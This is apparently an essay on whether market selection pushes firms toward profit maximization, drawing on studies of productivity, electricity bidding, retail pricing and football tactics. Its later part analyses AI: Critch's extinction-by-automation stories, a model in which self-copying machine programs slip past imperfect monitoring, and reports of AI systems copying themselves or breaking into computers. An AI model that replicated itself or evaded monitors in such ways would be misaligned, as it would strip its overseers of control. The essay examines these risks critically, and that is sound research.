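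Productivity predicted survival. Each year 9.1 percent of the firms in the least productive fifth closed, compared with 4.3 percent of those in the most productive fifth. Survival depended on the level of productivity, while growth depended on changes in productivity, as it had among the established firms. But selection was far from precise, since 29 percent of the firms that closed were in the top two fifths for productivity. Productivity accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in closures, while owners' characteristics such as age, education and experience accounted for about 11 percent.

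Profitability, measured as profit divided by sales, had no significant effect on survival and explained only 1.4 percent of the variation in growth. This is a problem for both Alchian and Friedman, who made profit the condition for survival. One reason for the result may be that profit is hard to measure in a very small business. The median firm in the survey reported a profit of 45 percent of its sales in its first year, probably because many owners took their own pay out of profit. Owners also differ in how much profit they require to stay in business. One with a good job offer may close a profitable shop, while another who loves the work may keep an unprofitable one open for years.

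The strength of selection also varied by industry. Changes in productivity explained about 20 percent of the variation in growth among low-technology firms but only 11 percent among high-technology firms. A young high-technology company can be unproductive for years while it develops a product. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri connected their result with an earlier finding by Decker and colleagues that the link between productivity and growth had weakened since the early 2000s, especially among young high-technology firms.

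### Widening gaps in Canada

Recent Canadian research suggests that the most productive firms do not always expand fastest. In *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025) used corporate tax records to compare firms' labour productivity with the growth of their fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. They found that firms in the middle of the productivity range expanded faster than both the least and the most productive firms.

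With a curve of this shape, an industry grows more slowly when its firms differ more in productivity. Suppose firms with middling productivity expand by 5 percent a year and firms at either extreme by 2 percent. If some firms move from the middle to the two extremes, the industry's growth falls even if its average productivity stays the same. Yang and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent increase in the spread of productivity was associated with a 0.06 percentage point fall in an industry's growth rate.

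Differences between Canadian firms have grown. In *Frontier Firms and Productivity Dispersion in Canada*, Gu (2019) found that the productivity gap between the top 1 percent of manufacturers and the rest widened between 1991 and 2015. In *The Aggregate Productivity Effect of Labour and Capital Market Distortions in Canada*, Chen and Tombe (2024) found that the return on an extra worker or an extra dollar of capital varied more between firms in 2015 than in 2001. If workers and capital moved quickly to the firms where they earned the most, these returns should have become more alike.

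Many unproductive small firms also remain in business. *The role of firm size in the Canada-U.S. labour productivity gap* (Gu and Lesica, 2025) reported that Canadian labour productivity fell from 83 percent of the American level in 2002 to 73 percent in 2019. It attributed 60 percent of the 2019 gap to Canada's larger share of small firms and to how far those firms lagged behind large ones.

But the largest firms need not be the most productive either. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* estimates that total factor productivity rises with a firm's revenue only up to the 90th percentile and falls sharply among the very largest firms. These firms seem to have grown because their methods work well at a large scale. Such a firm can be better at expanding than a smaller rival without getting more output from its inputs, so its success could not be predicted from productivity alone.

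Fontanelli (2023), in *Theories of market selection*, argues that real markets do not select the best firms, because differences in productivity persist and shifts in market share between firms contribute little to productivity growth. The second finding is better evidence than the first. Differences can persist because the market does not remove less productive firms, but selection may also be working steadily while the leading firms find new methods faster than the market can remove firms that use the old ones.

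### Could selection be stronger than it looks?

These studies may underestimate selection, partly because of errors in the data. If a firm misreports its workforce, it may appear productive one year and unproductive the next, which hides part of any real link between productivity and growth. An industry category may also include firms that hardly compete. Dosi and colleagues gave the example of Fiat, Audi and Ferrari, which all make cars but sell them to different buyers, so Ferrari's productivity may have no effect on Fiat's sales. Cantner, Krüger and Söllner looked only at compact cars in Germany and took into account each model's price and four of its characteristics. They found that market shares shifted towards the better models, as theories of selection predict.

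This is a good objection to the studies of growth across whole industries. It applies less to Foster and colleagues, who compared plants making nearly identical products and measured physical output directly. They still found that efficiency had only a modest effect on whether plants closed.

Another explanation is that efficient firms could grow but choose not to. In a 2009 abstract, Bottazzi and colleagues attributed the weak link between efficiency and growth to "large degrees of behavioural freedom". An owner may prefer a firm small enough to supervise personally, or may satisfice and stop expanding once the business earns enough. This explains the weak link, but it doesn't repair the argument based on retained earnings.

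Selection may also act mainly when firms open and close. The four-country study could not observe this, because firms could disappear from its databases for reasons other than closing, and it left out firms with fewer than 20 employees. It cites research finding that about half of new firms close within five years. Foster and colleagues estimate that the replacement of plants produced a quarter of productivity growth, which supports the idea that selection acts through opening and closing. But efficiency had only a small effect on which plants closed, so much of the gain may have come from new plants opening with better equipment. If so, the arrival of new methods mattered more than the removal of old ones.

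The most important reply is that a small effect can accumulate. When growth is noisy, productivity can explain little of its variance and still give a firm a steady advantage. In one of Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri's regressions, the level of productivity explained only about a tenth of 1 percent of the variance in growth. Yet the same estimate implies that a firm twice as productive as another grew about 2 percentage points a year faster. At that rate, the more productive firm would double in size relative to the other in about 35 years. The estimate is weak, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared each firm only with its own record in other years. But that comparison removes lasting differences between firms, which are the differences that selection would act on.

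### How long selection would take

The estimated chances of closing give a rough idea of how long selection would take. The table shows how long it would take an industry with equal numbers of better and worse firms to reach the point where nine out of ten surviving firms were better ones, if no new firms opened and each group's chance of closing stayed constant.

| Groups compared | Chance of closing (better and worse group) | Years until nine in ten are from the better group |
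|---|---|---|
| American plants one standard deviation above and below average in physical productivity | 18.8% and 21.2% in five years | 366 |
| American plants one standard deviation above and below average in demand | 15% and 25% in five years | 88 |
| New American firms in the top and bottom fifths for labour productivity | 4.27% and 9.13% a year | 42 |
| The same, ranked by the previous year's productivity | 4.59% and 7.25% a year | 78 |

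The last line is probably a better guide than the one above it, because a failing firm's sales often collapse in its final year, making it look less productive than it used to be. Even in the fastest case, about 84 percent of the better group would also have closed by the time that group made up nine-tenths of the survivors.

These times would be shorter if better firms also grew faster. New firms could lengthen them by bringing back poor methods or shorten them by copying good ones. But the largest uncertainty is how long a firm stays better than its rivals. Foster and colleagues estimated that plants kept 75 to 80 percent of their productivity lead after a year. If the new American firms' leads faded by 20 percent a year, and the difference in their chances of closing faded too, the firms that started in the better group would never make up more than about 57 percent of the survivors. If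 the leads faded by 5 percent a year, the limit would be about 74 percent.

Bottazzi and colleagues found that firms' efficiency leads barely faded from one year to the next in Italy and France. Part of the fading in the American data may come from measurement errors, since a plant that wrongly appeared efficient in one census would probably look ordinary in the next. Based on these estimates, selection would take several decades to several centuries if leads last. If they fade as quickly as the American data suggest, more time would not help, because most firms that started ahead would lose their lead before the market removed their rivals.

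## Whether surviving firms make profit-maximizing choices

Slow selection would matter less if firms chose well for other reasons, for instance because their managers reason carefully or copy successful rivals. To find out whether firms do choose well, researchers have to compare what a firm did with the most profitable thing it could have done. A firm's accounts show only what it did, but in a few settings researchers can also estimate what would have been most profitable.

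### Bidding for electricity in Texas

In September 2001 a new electricity market opened in Texas. Most power was still sold under contracts, but when demand differed from what companies had planned for, the grid operator held an auction to adjust production. Each generating company submitted a schedule of how much it would produce at each price, and all trades took place at the one price that balanced supply and demand.

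Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, had data on each company's bids and generating costs. For a given auction, they subtracted the rivals' offers from total demand at each price to find how much the company could sell at that price. They used this and the company's costs to calculate the most profitable price, then repeated the calculation for other levels of demand to find the best bidding schedule. The table shows how much some of the companies gained in an early evening hour, compared with not bidding.

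| Company | Actual gain per hour | Largest possible gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $3,422 | $4,333 | 79% |
| City of Bryan | $221 | $488 | 45% |
| TXU | $1,243 | $3,159 | 39% |
| Central Power and Light | $185 | $2,407 | 8% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | $140 | $2,380 | 6% |

Of the 35 companies, 22 achieved less than 20 percent. Most of them asked too much for extra power and offered too little for the right to cut back, so they seldom traded. In one auction Guadalupe had a generating unit that cost $28 per megawatt-hour to run. At a market price of $20, it could have turned the unit down, bought power to meet its contracts and saved $8 on each megawatt-hour. But it offered to cut production only if the price fell to $11.

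The best schedule depends on rivals' bids, which no company knew in advance. Hortaçsu and Puller therefore tested a simple rule that traders could have used at the time, which assumes rivals will bid as they did three days earlier. The rule would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 with perfect hindsight, so not knowing rivals' bids explains almost none of the gap.

The market was new, so this also tests the new-conditions claim. Some of the companies were utilities that had operated for decades under regulation and could not learn how to bid from their past success. The companies improved by about 3 percentage points every 100 days. At that pace, a company that started at 15 percent would need almost six years to reach Reliant's 79 percent.

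Bigger companies generally did better. Among those with their own traders, performance was about 9 points higher for each extra 100 megawatts of potential sales. Performance did not rise in the same way with exposure to the market. City-owned utilities did at least as well as investor-owned ones of the same size, and independent generating companies seem to have done worst, though these comparisons are imprecise.

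### One price for every town

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, although customers and competition vary widely from place to place. They estimated how strongly demand responds to price in different stores, and compared actual prices with the prices that would have maximized profit. By their estimate, the median chain gives up $16 million of profit a year.

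Suppose a chain has one store in each of two towns and pays 1 for each unit it sells. At a price of P, it sells P⁻² units in the first town and P⁻³ in the second. The most profitable prices are 2 and 1.5, which earn 0.250 and 0.148, or 0.398 in total. If the chain must charge the same price in both towns, its most profitable price is √3, or about 1.73, which earns 0.385. It then charges 13 percent too little in the first town and 15 percent too much in the second, but loses only 3 percent of its profit.

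This chain has chosen its single price perfectly, and an economist who compared it with other chains might conclude that it maximizes profit. Similarly, DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that average prices differed between chains broadly as profit maximization would imply. As with the firm that kept a fixed markup, whether behaviour looks like maximization depends on which differences in conditions the researcher examines.

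A uniform price may also have a benefit that such estimates miss. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) reports a Columbia Business School study of digital-camera sales in 1,600 local markets, which found that national pricing can be more profitable for large chains, depending on the competition they face. This may be because a chain that sets prices town by town risks a price war wherever it has a strong rival. A chain with a national price has less reason to cut it for one town, so its rivals face less risk of being undercut. If this effect matters for grocery chains, part of the $16 million is not a loss.

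### Fourth down

The best choice is easier to estimate for one decision that American football coaches make. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. On fourth down it usually kicks, either at the goal for three points or far downfield so that the opponent starts from a worse position. It can instead "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards. If it fails, the opponent gets the ball at that point on the field.

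In *Do Firms Maximize?* (2005, the working version of a 2006 article), Romer used this decision to test the argument that competition pushes firms towards maximizing profit, which he traced to Alchian, Friedman and others. A team's tactics affect its profit mainly by helping it win, so he could test whether teams maximized their chance of winning. Conditions seemed to favour maximizing, since coaches earned about $3 million a year, more than a fifth lost or left their jobs each year, and they could all watch one another's decisions.

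Romer first estimated what it is worth to start a new set of downs at each point on the field. If V is the value of a situation, then

V = E[P + B × V′],

where E means the average outcome, P is the team's net points before the next situation, V′ is the value of that next situation to whoever has the ball, and B is 1 if the same team still has it and −1 if the opponent does. Using the first quarters of 732 professional games from 1998 to 2000, he found the values that best satisfied this equation everywhere on the field at once. He then used them to compare the results of kicks with those of going for it. Because teams rarely went for it, he judged their chances from plays on third down.

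Suppose a team faces fourth down two yards from the opponent's goal line. A kick almost certainly scores three points, which are worth 2.4 after subtracting the value of the opponent's next possession. A touchdown is worth 6.4 after the same subtraction. A failed attempt at a touchdown is still worth about 1.5 points, because the opponent takes over so close to its own goal line. The team should therefore try for the touchdown if its chance of success, p, satisfies 6.4p + 1.5(1 − p) > 2.4, or p > 18 percent. The actual chance was about 45 percent, and trying would have raised the probability of winning the game by about 3 percentage points, but teams in this position kicked all nine times.

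Across all field positions, teams faced 1,068 fourth downs on which going for it was better on average, and they kicked on 959 of them. They hardly ever went for it when kicking was better. Romer estimated that a team that corrected the error throughout every game would win about one more game every three seasons.

If coaches knew things that these averages leave out, such as an injury or a strong wind, their teams should have done unusually well when they went for it, but they did not. Aaron Schatz of the website Football Outsiders objected in Scientific American that defences would adapt if teams went for it more often. But Romer had found that attempts on fourth down turned out almost exactly like plays on third down, when defences already have a strong reason to stop the team. Two yards from the goal line, defences would have to cut the success rate by more than half to make kicking the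 better choice.

The coaches may have cared about something other than winning. To justify a typical kick, a coach would have to mind a fall in his team's chances of winning about three times as much as he welcomed an equal rise. Romer proposed that if coaches preferred caution, they would keep kicking, but if they were misjudging the odds, better data and analysis would gradually change their choices. Between 2002 and 2006 they went for it about as often as before, but since about 2018 they have gone for it much more often. This suggests that much of the earlier caution was a mistake, and that the mistake lasted well over a decade after Romer pointed it out.

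Owners didn't replace the cautious coaches sooner because the error was too small for them to see. An average team's number of wins varies by about two a season through luck alone, while the better tactics add only a third of a win. The extra wins would take roughly 140 seasons to add up to twice the typical effect of luck over the same period. League teams also don't face a steady stream of new competitors, so football is a better test of how well coaches learn and owners choose them than of selection among firms.

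### Better methods that nobody had adopted

Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert, Aprajit Mahajan, David McKenzie and John Roberts looked for a related kind of failure in an experiment on Indian textile plants. They showed that the plants could be run much better, but did not calculate the best way to run them. Starting in 2008, they gave a randomly chosen group of weaving plants five months of free consulting. The consultants spent the first month on diagnosis and the rest helping managers adopt 38 standard practices, such as recording defects, maintaining looms and tracking yarn. The other plants received only the diagnosis.

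Before the experiment, a faulty loom could spoil cloth for weeks because nobody was responsible for tracing defects back to it. Some firms had stocks of yarn they did not know about. The plants that received the full treatment went from using about a quarter of the practices to almost two thirds. According to Innovation Growth Lab, these plants cut defects by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, and raised output by 9.4 percent. IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India* reports that profit rose by about $325,000 per plant a year and that the treated firms went on to open more plants. These gains are large, but the figures are uncertain because the experiment covered only 17 firms.

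Firms elsewhere had used these practices for decades. NBER's *Does Management Matter?* explains that the owners had often never heard of them or did not see how the practices could help. Competition had not forced the owners to adopt them either, because tariffs kept out foreign cloth, and both new entrants and well-run firms found it hard to expand. Enke had restricted his argument to industries with intense competition, so he could have excluded this one. But many other industries also have tariffs or obstacles to growth.

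Alchian expected firms to copy whatever their successful rivals had in common. For *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned after nine years and found that many of the practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study. The original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time. The treated plants still used clearly more of the practices than the others, by 19.7 percentage points according to a World Bank blog post about the follow-up.

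### Small errors with large effects

The survivor claim allows for firms that only nearly maximize profit, and some of these errors might be small enough to fit. As with the bakeries in Enke's example, a mistake near the best choice costs little. In general, if π(x) is the profit from choice x and x* is the best choice, then for small errors

π(x*) − π(x) ≈ ½ |π″(x*)| (x − x*)²,

where π″ measures how sharply the profit curve bends at its peak. Halving the error therefore cuts the loss to a quarter. This is why the retail chain in the example could misprice by 13 and 15 percent and lose only 3 percent of its profit.

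But George Akerlof and Janet Yellen pointed out in 1985, in *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?*, that an error that costs a firm almost nothing can still matter a great deal for the whole economy. Suppose total spending and firms' costs both fall by 4 percent. If every firm cuts its prices by 4 percent, people can buy as much as before. A firm that leaves its price unchanged loses only about 0.5 percent of its profit if its price elasticity of demand is 3. But if every firm does so, people can buy 4 percent less, and output falls by 4 percent. If spending and costs fell by 1 percent instead, each firm would lose only 0.03 percent of its profit, and output would still fall by 1 percent.

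*Demand disturbances and aggregate fluctuations* applies the same reasoning to hiring. In a fully classical economy, a change in demand changes only prices. If some firms are nearly rational and hire and produce more whenever demand rises, output can fluctuate too. Arguing that firms' errors are small therefore supports the survivor claim but weakens the aggregate claim, because an industry or economy of near-maximizers need not behave like one of maximizers.

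The Texas auctions show such an effect in practice. They handled only 2 to 5 percent of the state's electricity, so a company could bid badly in them and still do well overall. Yet Hortaçsu and Puller estimated that the power traded there cost 27 percent more to produce than necessary. About four fifths of the excess came from companies that priced themselves out of the auction, and the rest from the leading bidders' use of market power. This estimate is based on only 62 auctions, mostly from the market's first six months. Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2017), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, also found that poor bidding raised production costs in Texas.

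### Is it worth finding the best choice?

Economists can also defend a firm that makes an expensive error if avoiding it would cost more. Hortaçsu and Puller favoured this explanation for the small Texas companies. One market participant told them that even a simple trading desk would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. The running cost alone comes to $114 for every hour of the year. Denton's city utility could have gained at most $31 in the evening hour they studied, so a trading desk would not have been worth the cost.

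Most of the companies had more to gain. Only three of the 35 gave up less than $114 in that hour, and Guadalupe gave up about $2,240. Losses of that size in two hours of each weekday would exceed the yearly cost of running a desk. A small company could also pay a trading firm to bid for it. Several bidders said they lacked the resources to check how well they had bid, and found the study useful for this reason. A company that has never estimated its losses can't have weighed them against the cost of a trading desk. Even if such a company was right to stay out of the auction, it was only by luck, and its behaviour fits satisficing better than a careful calculation of costs.

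The cost of analysis justifies the retail chains' pricing even less, since $16 million a year would pay for 80 analysts at $200,000 each. Among the possible causes, DellaVigna and Gentzkow emphasize managerial inertia and concern for the brand's image. If shoppers would resent paying more than people in the next town, uniform prices may be close to profit-maximizing, because the estimate leaves out the cost of losing those shoppers' goodwill. If the cause is inertia, the chain is forgoing profit it could have earned.

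The football analysis needed only public records and cost very little compared with a coach's salary. A defender of the claim that firms maximize profit can fairly call a loss of one win every three seasons small, but not a loss of 3 percentage points on a single play near the goal line.

Neither defence covers the Indian plants, where the loss was large and the remedy cheap. According to Innovation Growth Lab, the consulting cost $75,000 per treated plant at a half-price research rate. Even at four times that price, a year's extra profit would have covered it. The owners can still be said to have maximized profit in the sense that they did the best they could with what they knew, since people can't decide whether to learn about a practice they have never heard of. But a firm can meet that definition while missing $325,000 a year per plant, and an economist who assumed that it used the best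 available methods would predict its behaviour wrongly.

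## Selection arguments made about AI systems

Economists have mostly used selection to defend the convenient assumption that firms maximize profit, while writers on AI have used it to support warnings. If selection can make firms act as if they had that goal, it might also make AI systems act as if they had goals that nobody intended.

### Goal-directed results without goals

*Unconscious Economics*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, makes much the same argument as Alchian and distinguishes three ways in which incentives change behaviour. Suppose a website pays people for each view of their videos. Some will deliberately write misleading titles. Others will make more of whatever did well last month, and drift towards such titles without deciding to. Even if nobody changes, those whose natural style is slightly more sensational will attract larger audiences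 and crowd out the rest. The post suggests that the second and third effects may matter more than the first, and asks why economics courses seldom teach them. One reader replied that David Friedman, Milton Friedman's son, explains in the first chapter of his textbook *Price Theory* that people can behave rationally through trial and error, without any reasoning.

A review posted below *Unconscious Economics* argues that building AI systems without goals may not prevent harmful behavior, because selection will often produce the same effects as a goal would. Building such systems is a common response to the fear, held by many people, that a powerful AI system with a goal would pursue it in harmful ways. The review makes the same objection to training methods designed to avoid "inner optimizers", meaning trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach some goal. It argues that the training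 process will push a system without an inner optimizer to misbehave "in exactly the same ways".

That last step goes too far. Selection can reproduce misbehaviour that has already scored well, but the review gives no reason to expect it to reproduce what an optimizer would do in a new situation. Suppose a company tries many versions of a customer-service system and keeps the ones with the best ratings. If flattery raises ratings, the surviving versions will flatter customers, though none of them is optimizing for ratings. Then the company starts scoring the system on how few customers ask for refunds. A system that optimized its score would search for new ways to raise it, such as hiding the refund form. The selected system would go on flattering people, like the firm that kept its fixed markup after demand changed. Later versions would hide the form only if one happened to do so and the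 company kept it.

The review considers Nelson and Winter's theory the most notable attempt to base economics on selection, but calls their models "not very good" because they cover only firms, are used to find a state in which each firm stops changing, and rely on simulation instead of general proofs. The complaint about simulation is partly fair. But the review also says that nobody better seems to have come along since, which overlooks Blume and Easley, and Dutta and Radner, who proved general theorems about selection. Several of those theorems count against the review's own argument, because they describe conditions in which selection favours something other than the best maximizer.

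### Companies that run themselves

Andrew Critch, a researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, made a selection argument about whole economies. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021) contains several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine causing it.

In the main story, software firms sell a management assistant that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers use it to automate their own jobs, and companies that don't automate fall behind their competitors. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, because companies run by people are too slow. At first people enjoy plentiful cheap goods. But the companies' real objectives are whatever training left in the software, which roughly amounts to maximizing production. Eventually they use up things that people need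 and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen. The ending is the same in two other versions, one in which engineers automate their jobs before managers do and one in which the banks automate themselves too.

Critch describes this as a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the stories, competitive pressure similarly keeps the world on the same course. Critch advises against treating the process as an agent, but he thinks it affects which remedies will work. Making each AI system care about people may not be enough, so he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

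This is a version of the aggregate claim, and it depends on how strong the pressure is. The firm data suggest that markets often remove worse firms slowly, but companies can buy software as soon as they see a rival doing well with it, without any firm going bankrupt first. Critch's story is therefore more plausible if it relies on deliberate imitation than on the closure of firms that don't automate.

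Critics in the comments below the post raised a more basic objection. If an automated company's AI serves the owners faithfully, the company can invest and compete as hard as any rival and still give the owners what it earns. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, makes a similar point about "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could slowly lose control even if no AI system was misaligned. He argues that AIs aligned with particular people would compete on those people's behalf and give them the surplus, even without any coordination.

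The strength of this objection depends on how much serving people slows a company's growth. Suppose that a company which reinvests everything grows by 20 percent a year, and that a rival pays its owners enough to reduce its growth to 19 percent. After 50 years the rival is still about two thirds as large. But suppose the main drag on growth is delay, and that a company whose owners insist on reviewing the AI's decisions grows by only 10 percent a year. After 50 years it is only about 1 percent as large as a company that reviews nothing. Its board might therefore tell the AI to stop asking for review, although every board would prefer that all of them kept reviewing. The owners would then lose control even though the AI obeyed them at each step. The objection works well against the idea that companies must stop paying their owners, but less well against the idea that they must stop consulting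 them.

Competition also doesn't determine what an economy produces, because companies earn money by supplying what buyers demand. Another writer on LessWrong compares this to the peacock's tail. The tail is a burden, but peahens prefer it, so their preferences help determine which peacocks are "fit". In the same way, if people will pay for safe products and clean water, companies that provide them can prosper. This weakens Critch's story as long as people do much of the buying, but less so once automated companies buy mainly from one another.

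### An economy of machines that build machines

Critch used stories, while the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes proved a theorem. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes 2023) had announced the main result by October 2023, and a draft dated 25 January 2024 (Ely and Szentes 2024) gives the full model. Every firm in the model maximizes profit, and selection acts on the software in the firms' machines.

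The economy uses machines and electricity to produce output, which can be either consumer goods or new machines. Machines last for one period, and the supply of electricity is fixed. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 units of electricity and that n machines sharing it produce 400n/(n + 100) units of output.

| Machines | Total output | Output needed to replace the machines | Goods left for people |
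|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People are best off with 100 machines. Each machine then gets one unit of electricity and produces two units of output. One unit replaces the machine, and the other is goods.

Each firm runs one machine and decides how much electricity to give it, but the machine's program determines how the output is divided. A program with the number h first builds h machines, then turns any remaining output into goods. It copies itself onto every machine it builds. The efficient program has h = 1.

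Suppose a copying error produces a machine with h = 1.1. With one unit of electricity, it builds 1.1 machines but only 0.9 units of goods, and the new machines inherit the error. If every machine gets the same amount of electricity, the faulty ones multiply by 1.1 in each generation while the others only replace themselves. The faulty machines' share of the population would grow from one in a million to one in a hundred in about 97 generations.

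*An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey that discusses this model, also considers AI systems that shop for people. Their mistakes need not distort prices if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Errors in how many copies a machine builds of itself are more dangerous, because errors that lead to too many copies spread, while errors that lead to too few die out.

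### What prices can and cannot stop

Ely and Szentes first suppose that buyers can see exactly what each program does, so machines with different programs can sell at different prices. In the example, suppose that a unit of goods, a unit of electricity and an efficient machine each cost $1, and that faulty machines sell for nothing. A firm with an efficient machine spends $2 and earns $2, half from goods and half from the replacement machine. A firm that ran a faulty machine would pay $1 for electricity and get 90 cents' worth of goods and 1.1 worthless machines. It would do better to leave the machine off, so the machine would build no copies.

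But the theorem shows only that full visibility makes it possible for prices to keep faulty machines from spreading, not that they will. If faulty machines also sold for $1, a firm that used one would earn $0.90 from goods and $1.10 from machines, and would break even like everyone else. It would give the machine a full unit of electricity, and the faulty program would spread.

At the other extreme, buyers cannot distinguish the machines at all. All machines sell at the same price and receive the same electricity, so any program with h above 1 can invade the efficient economy. The only stable outcome is the last line of the table, with 300 machines that are each programmed to build as many machines as they can. Each receives a third of a unit of electricity, which is just enough to build one successor and leaves nothing for people. A program designed to build more would lack the electricity,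 and one that built 0.9 machines and some goods would gradually disappear. Machines and electricity are both free, because neither produces anything that people will pay for.

The main result covers the cases in between, where buyers see a reading for each machine equal to the number of machines its builder made plus a random error X between −a and a. Readings for efficient machines therefore fall between 1 − a and 1 + a. Because almost all machines are efficient at first, buyers treat any reading in that range as normal and pay the full price. They can identify a faulty program only when the reading is above 1 + a.

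Suppose the worst for the faulty machines, that firms destroy every machine they expose. The number of faulty machines is then multiplied in each generation by

h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. At h = 1 this equals one. It rises as h increases from 1 if the gain from building slightly more machines exceeds the added risk of exposure. Ely and Szentes assume that errors near the limit a become vanishingly rare. For a very small excess, the added risk is then negligible compared with the gain, so some faulty program can always spread.

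The next table gives an example with a = 0.1, in which errors become steadily rarer on either side of zero.

| Machines built per machine | Chance of exposure | Change in number per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | +0.09% |
| 1.005 | 0.125% | +0.37% |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.50% |
| 1.02 | 2% | −0.04% |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8% |

Monitoring stops large errors but not small ones. Ely and Szentes prove that this holds however small *a* is, and that the outcome with no consumer goods is again the only stable one. Blume and Easley's profit maximizers could keep making the wrong mix of goods, but the agents in Ely and Szentes's model end up making nothing that people want.

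### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The theorem doesn't show how fast faulty programs would spread. If firms destroyed every machine they exposed, the fastest-growing faulty program in the example with a = 0.1 would need about 1,900 generations to grow from one machine in a million to one in a hundred, or about 184,000 if monitoring were ten times as precise. Growth would be faster if firms let some exposed machines run. Still, an economy that is unstable in this sense might last longer than anyone would care about. The theorem also doesn't show how an economy would get from the good outcome to the bad one, because its calculations apply only while faulty machines are too rare to affect prices.

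The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. If all errors up to the limit of 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that built 1.01 copies would face a 5 percent risk of exposure. Destroying the exposed machines would then be enough to stop this type from spreading, because its numbers would fall by 4 percent per generation.

A more important assumption is that buyers act only on proof. If a regulator scrapped every batch of machines with a reading above 1.09, it would destroy about one efficient batch in 200, because efficient machines sometimes produce readings as high as 1.10. But in the example, every program that built more than one machine would then lose ground to the efficient one. No single buyer has a reason to apply such a rule, because almost every machine with a reading of 1.095 is good. The theorem is therefore about the limits of market prices. It doesn't show that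 imperfect monitoring must fail when someone is willing to throw away good machines for everyone's benefit.

The model also assumes that people cannot change the software. Real developers can rewrite or retrain a program, and they can detect copying errors by comparing the new file with the old one, even if they don't understand the program. The model fits better if each generation of AI helps design or train the next, because a new system will then differ from its predecessor on purpose, and comparing the files will not reveal which differences are harmful.

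Finally, the outcome with no goods may be less stable than it looks. Electricity is free in that outcome, so a firm could give a machine much more than the usual third of a unit and see what it makes. Most machines would only build more machines, but one with h = 1.2 would build 1.2 copies and then up to 2.8 units of goods, which the firm could sell to people who had none. The machine's program would be profitable and able to spread. Ely and Szentes exclude this by assuming that an unusual machine gets the same electricity as the others because nobody can tell it apart. A firm that experimented, like those in Winter's innovating remnant, might find such a machine.

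### Who decides which systems multiply

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made a broader argument. He pointed out that AI systems vary, that some spread more than others, and that new systems inherit features from old ones. These are the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures. Hendrycks expected companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to the most effective AI agents, and those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply in *The Selfish Machine* that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too, yet it has made many breeds gentle and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or did not breed from them. AI developers likewise choose with some foresight which systems to keep, so the process is less Darwinian than evolution in the wild. They argue that competition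 need not change this, since airlines compete fiercely and flying has still become safer because passengers and regulators demand it. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which copied themselves and competed without human supervision could be very dangerous.

Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding shows that selection need not favour selfishness, but it does not show that breeders will get what they want. They note that people have bred some dogs to be vicious, and that an army could do the same with AI. In Ely and Szentes's model, people control all the electricity and decide which machines to buy, but harmful programs still spread because each buyer looks only at the price and reading of a single machine. A dog breeder who removes every doubtful animal is less like these buyers than like the regulator who scraps doubtful batches. The outcome therefore depends on both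 who controls the copying and what that person has a reason to check.

A breeder can also select only for what tests reveal. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without their control. Their response to Boudry's criticism of that paper, *Reply to Boudry* (2026), argues that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of finding no such failure. Selection based on such tests would hardly distinguish this system from a safe one.

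These writers disagree most about how soon AI systems might escape human control over their reproduction. Boudry accepts the distinction between breeding and uncontrolled evolution, but *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) presents his view that uncontrolled evolution is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not come from evolution. Copying alone also doesn't produce selection, which requires variation too. But Müller and colleagues do not want to wait until selection has begun. They recommend centralized and complete human control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

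## Which of the conditions a trained or searched AI collective meets

Selection among firms works only if firms differ, their ways of acting persist, and success leads to growth or imitation. It must also be strong enough to have an effect before circumstances change, and the outcome depends on whose success counts. Three processes could put similar pressure on an AI collective. Developers can train its components together on one team score. They can instead leave the components unchanged and run an automated search for a better workflow, meaning the components' roles, instructions and connections. Companies run by AI can also compete in a market.

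### How training differs from selection among firms

Selection among firms changes which firms are in an industry, whereas training changes the components themselves. Let J be the team's score and θᵢ the adjustable numbers inside component i. Gradient training repeatedly replaces each θᵢ with

θᵢ + η ∂J/∂θᵢ,

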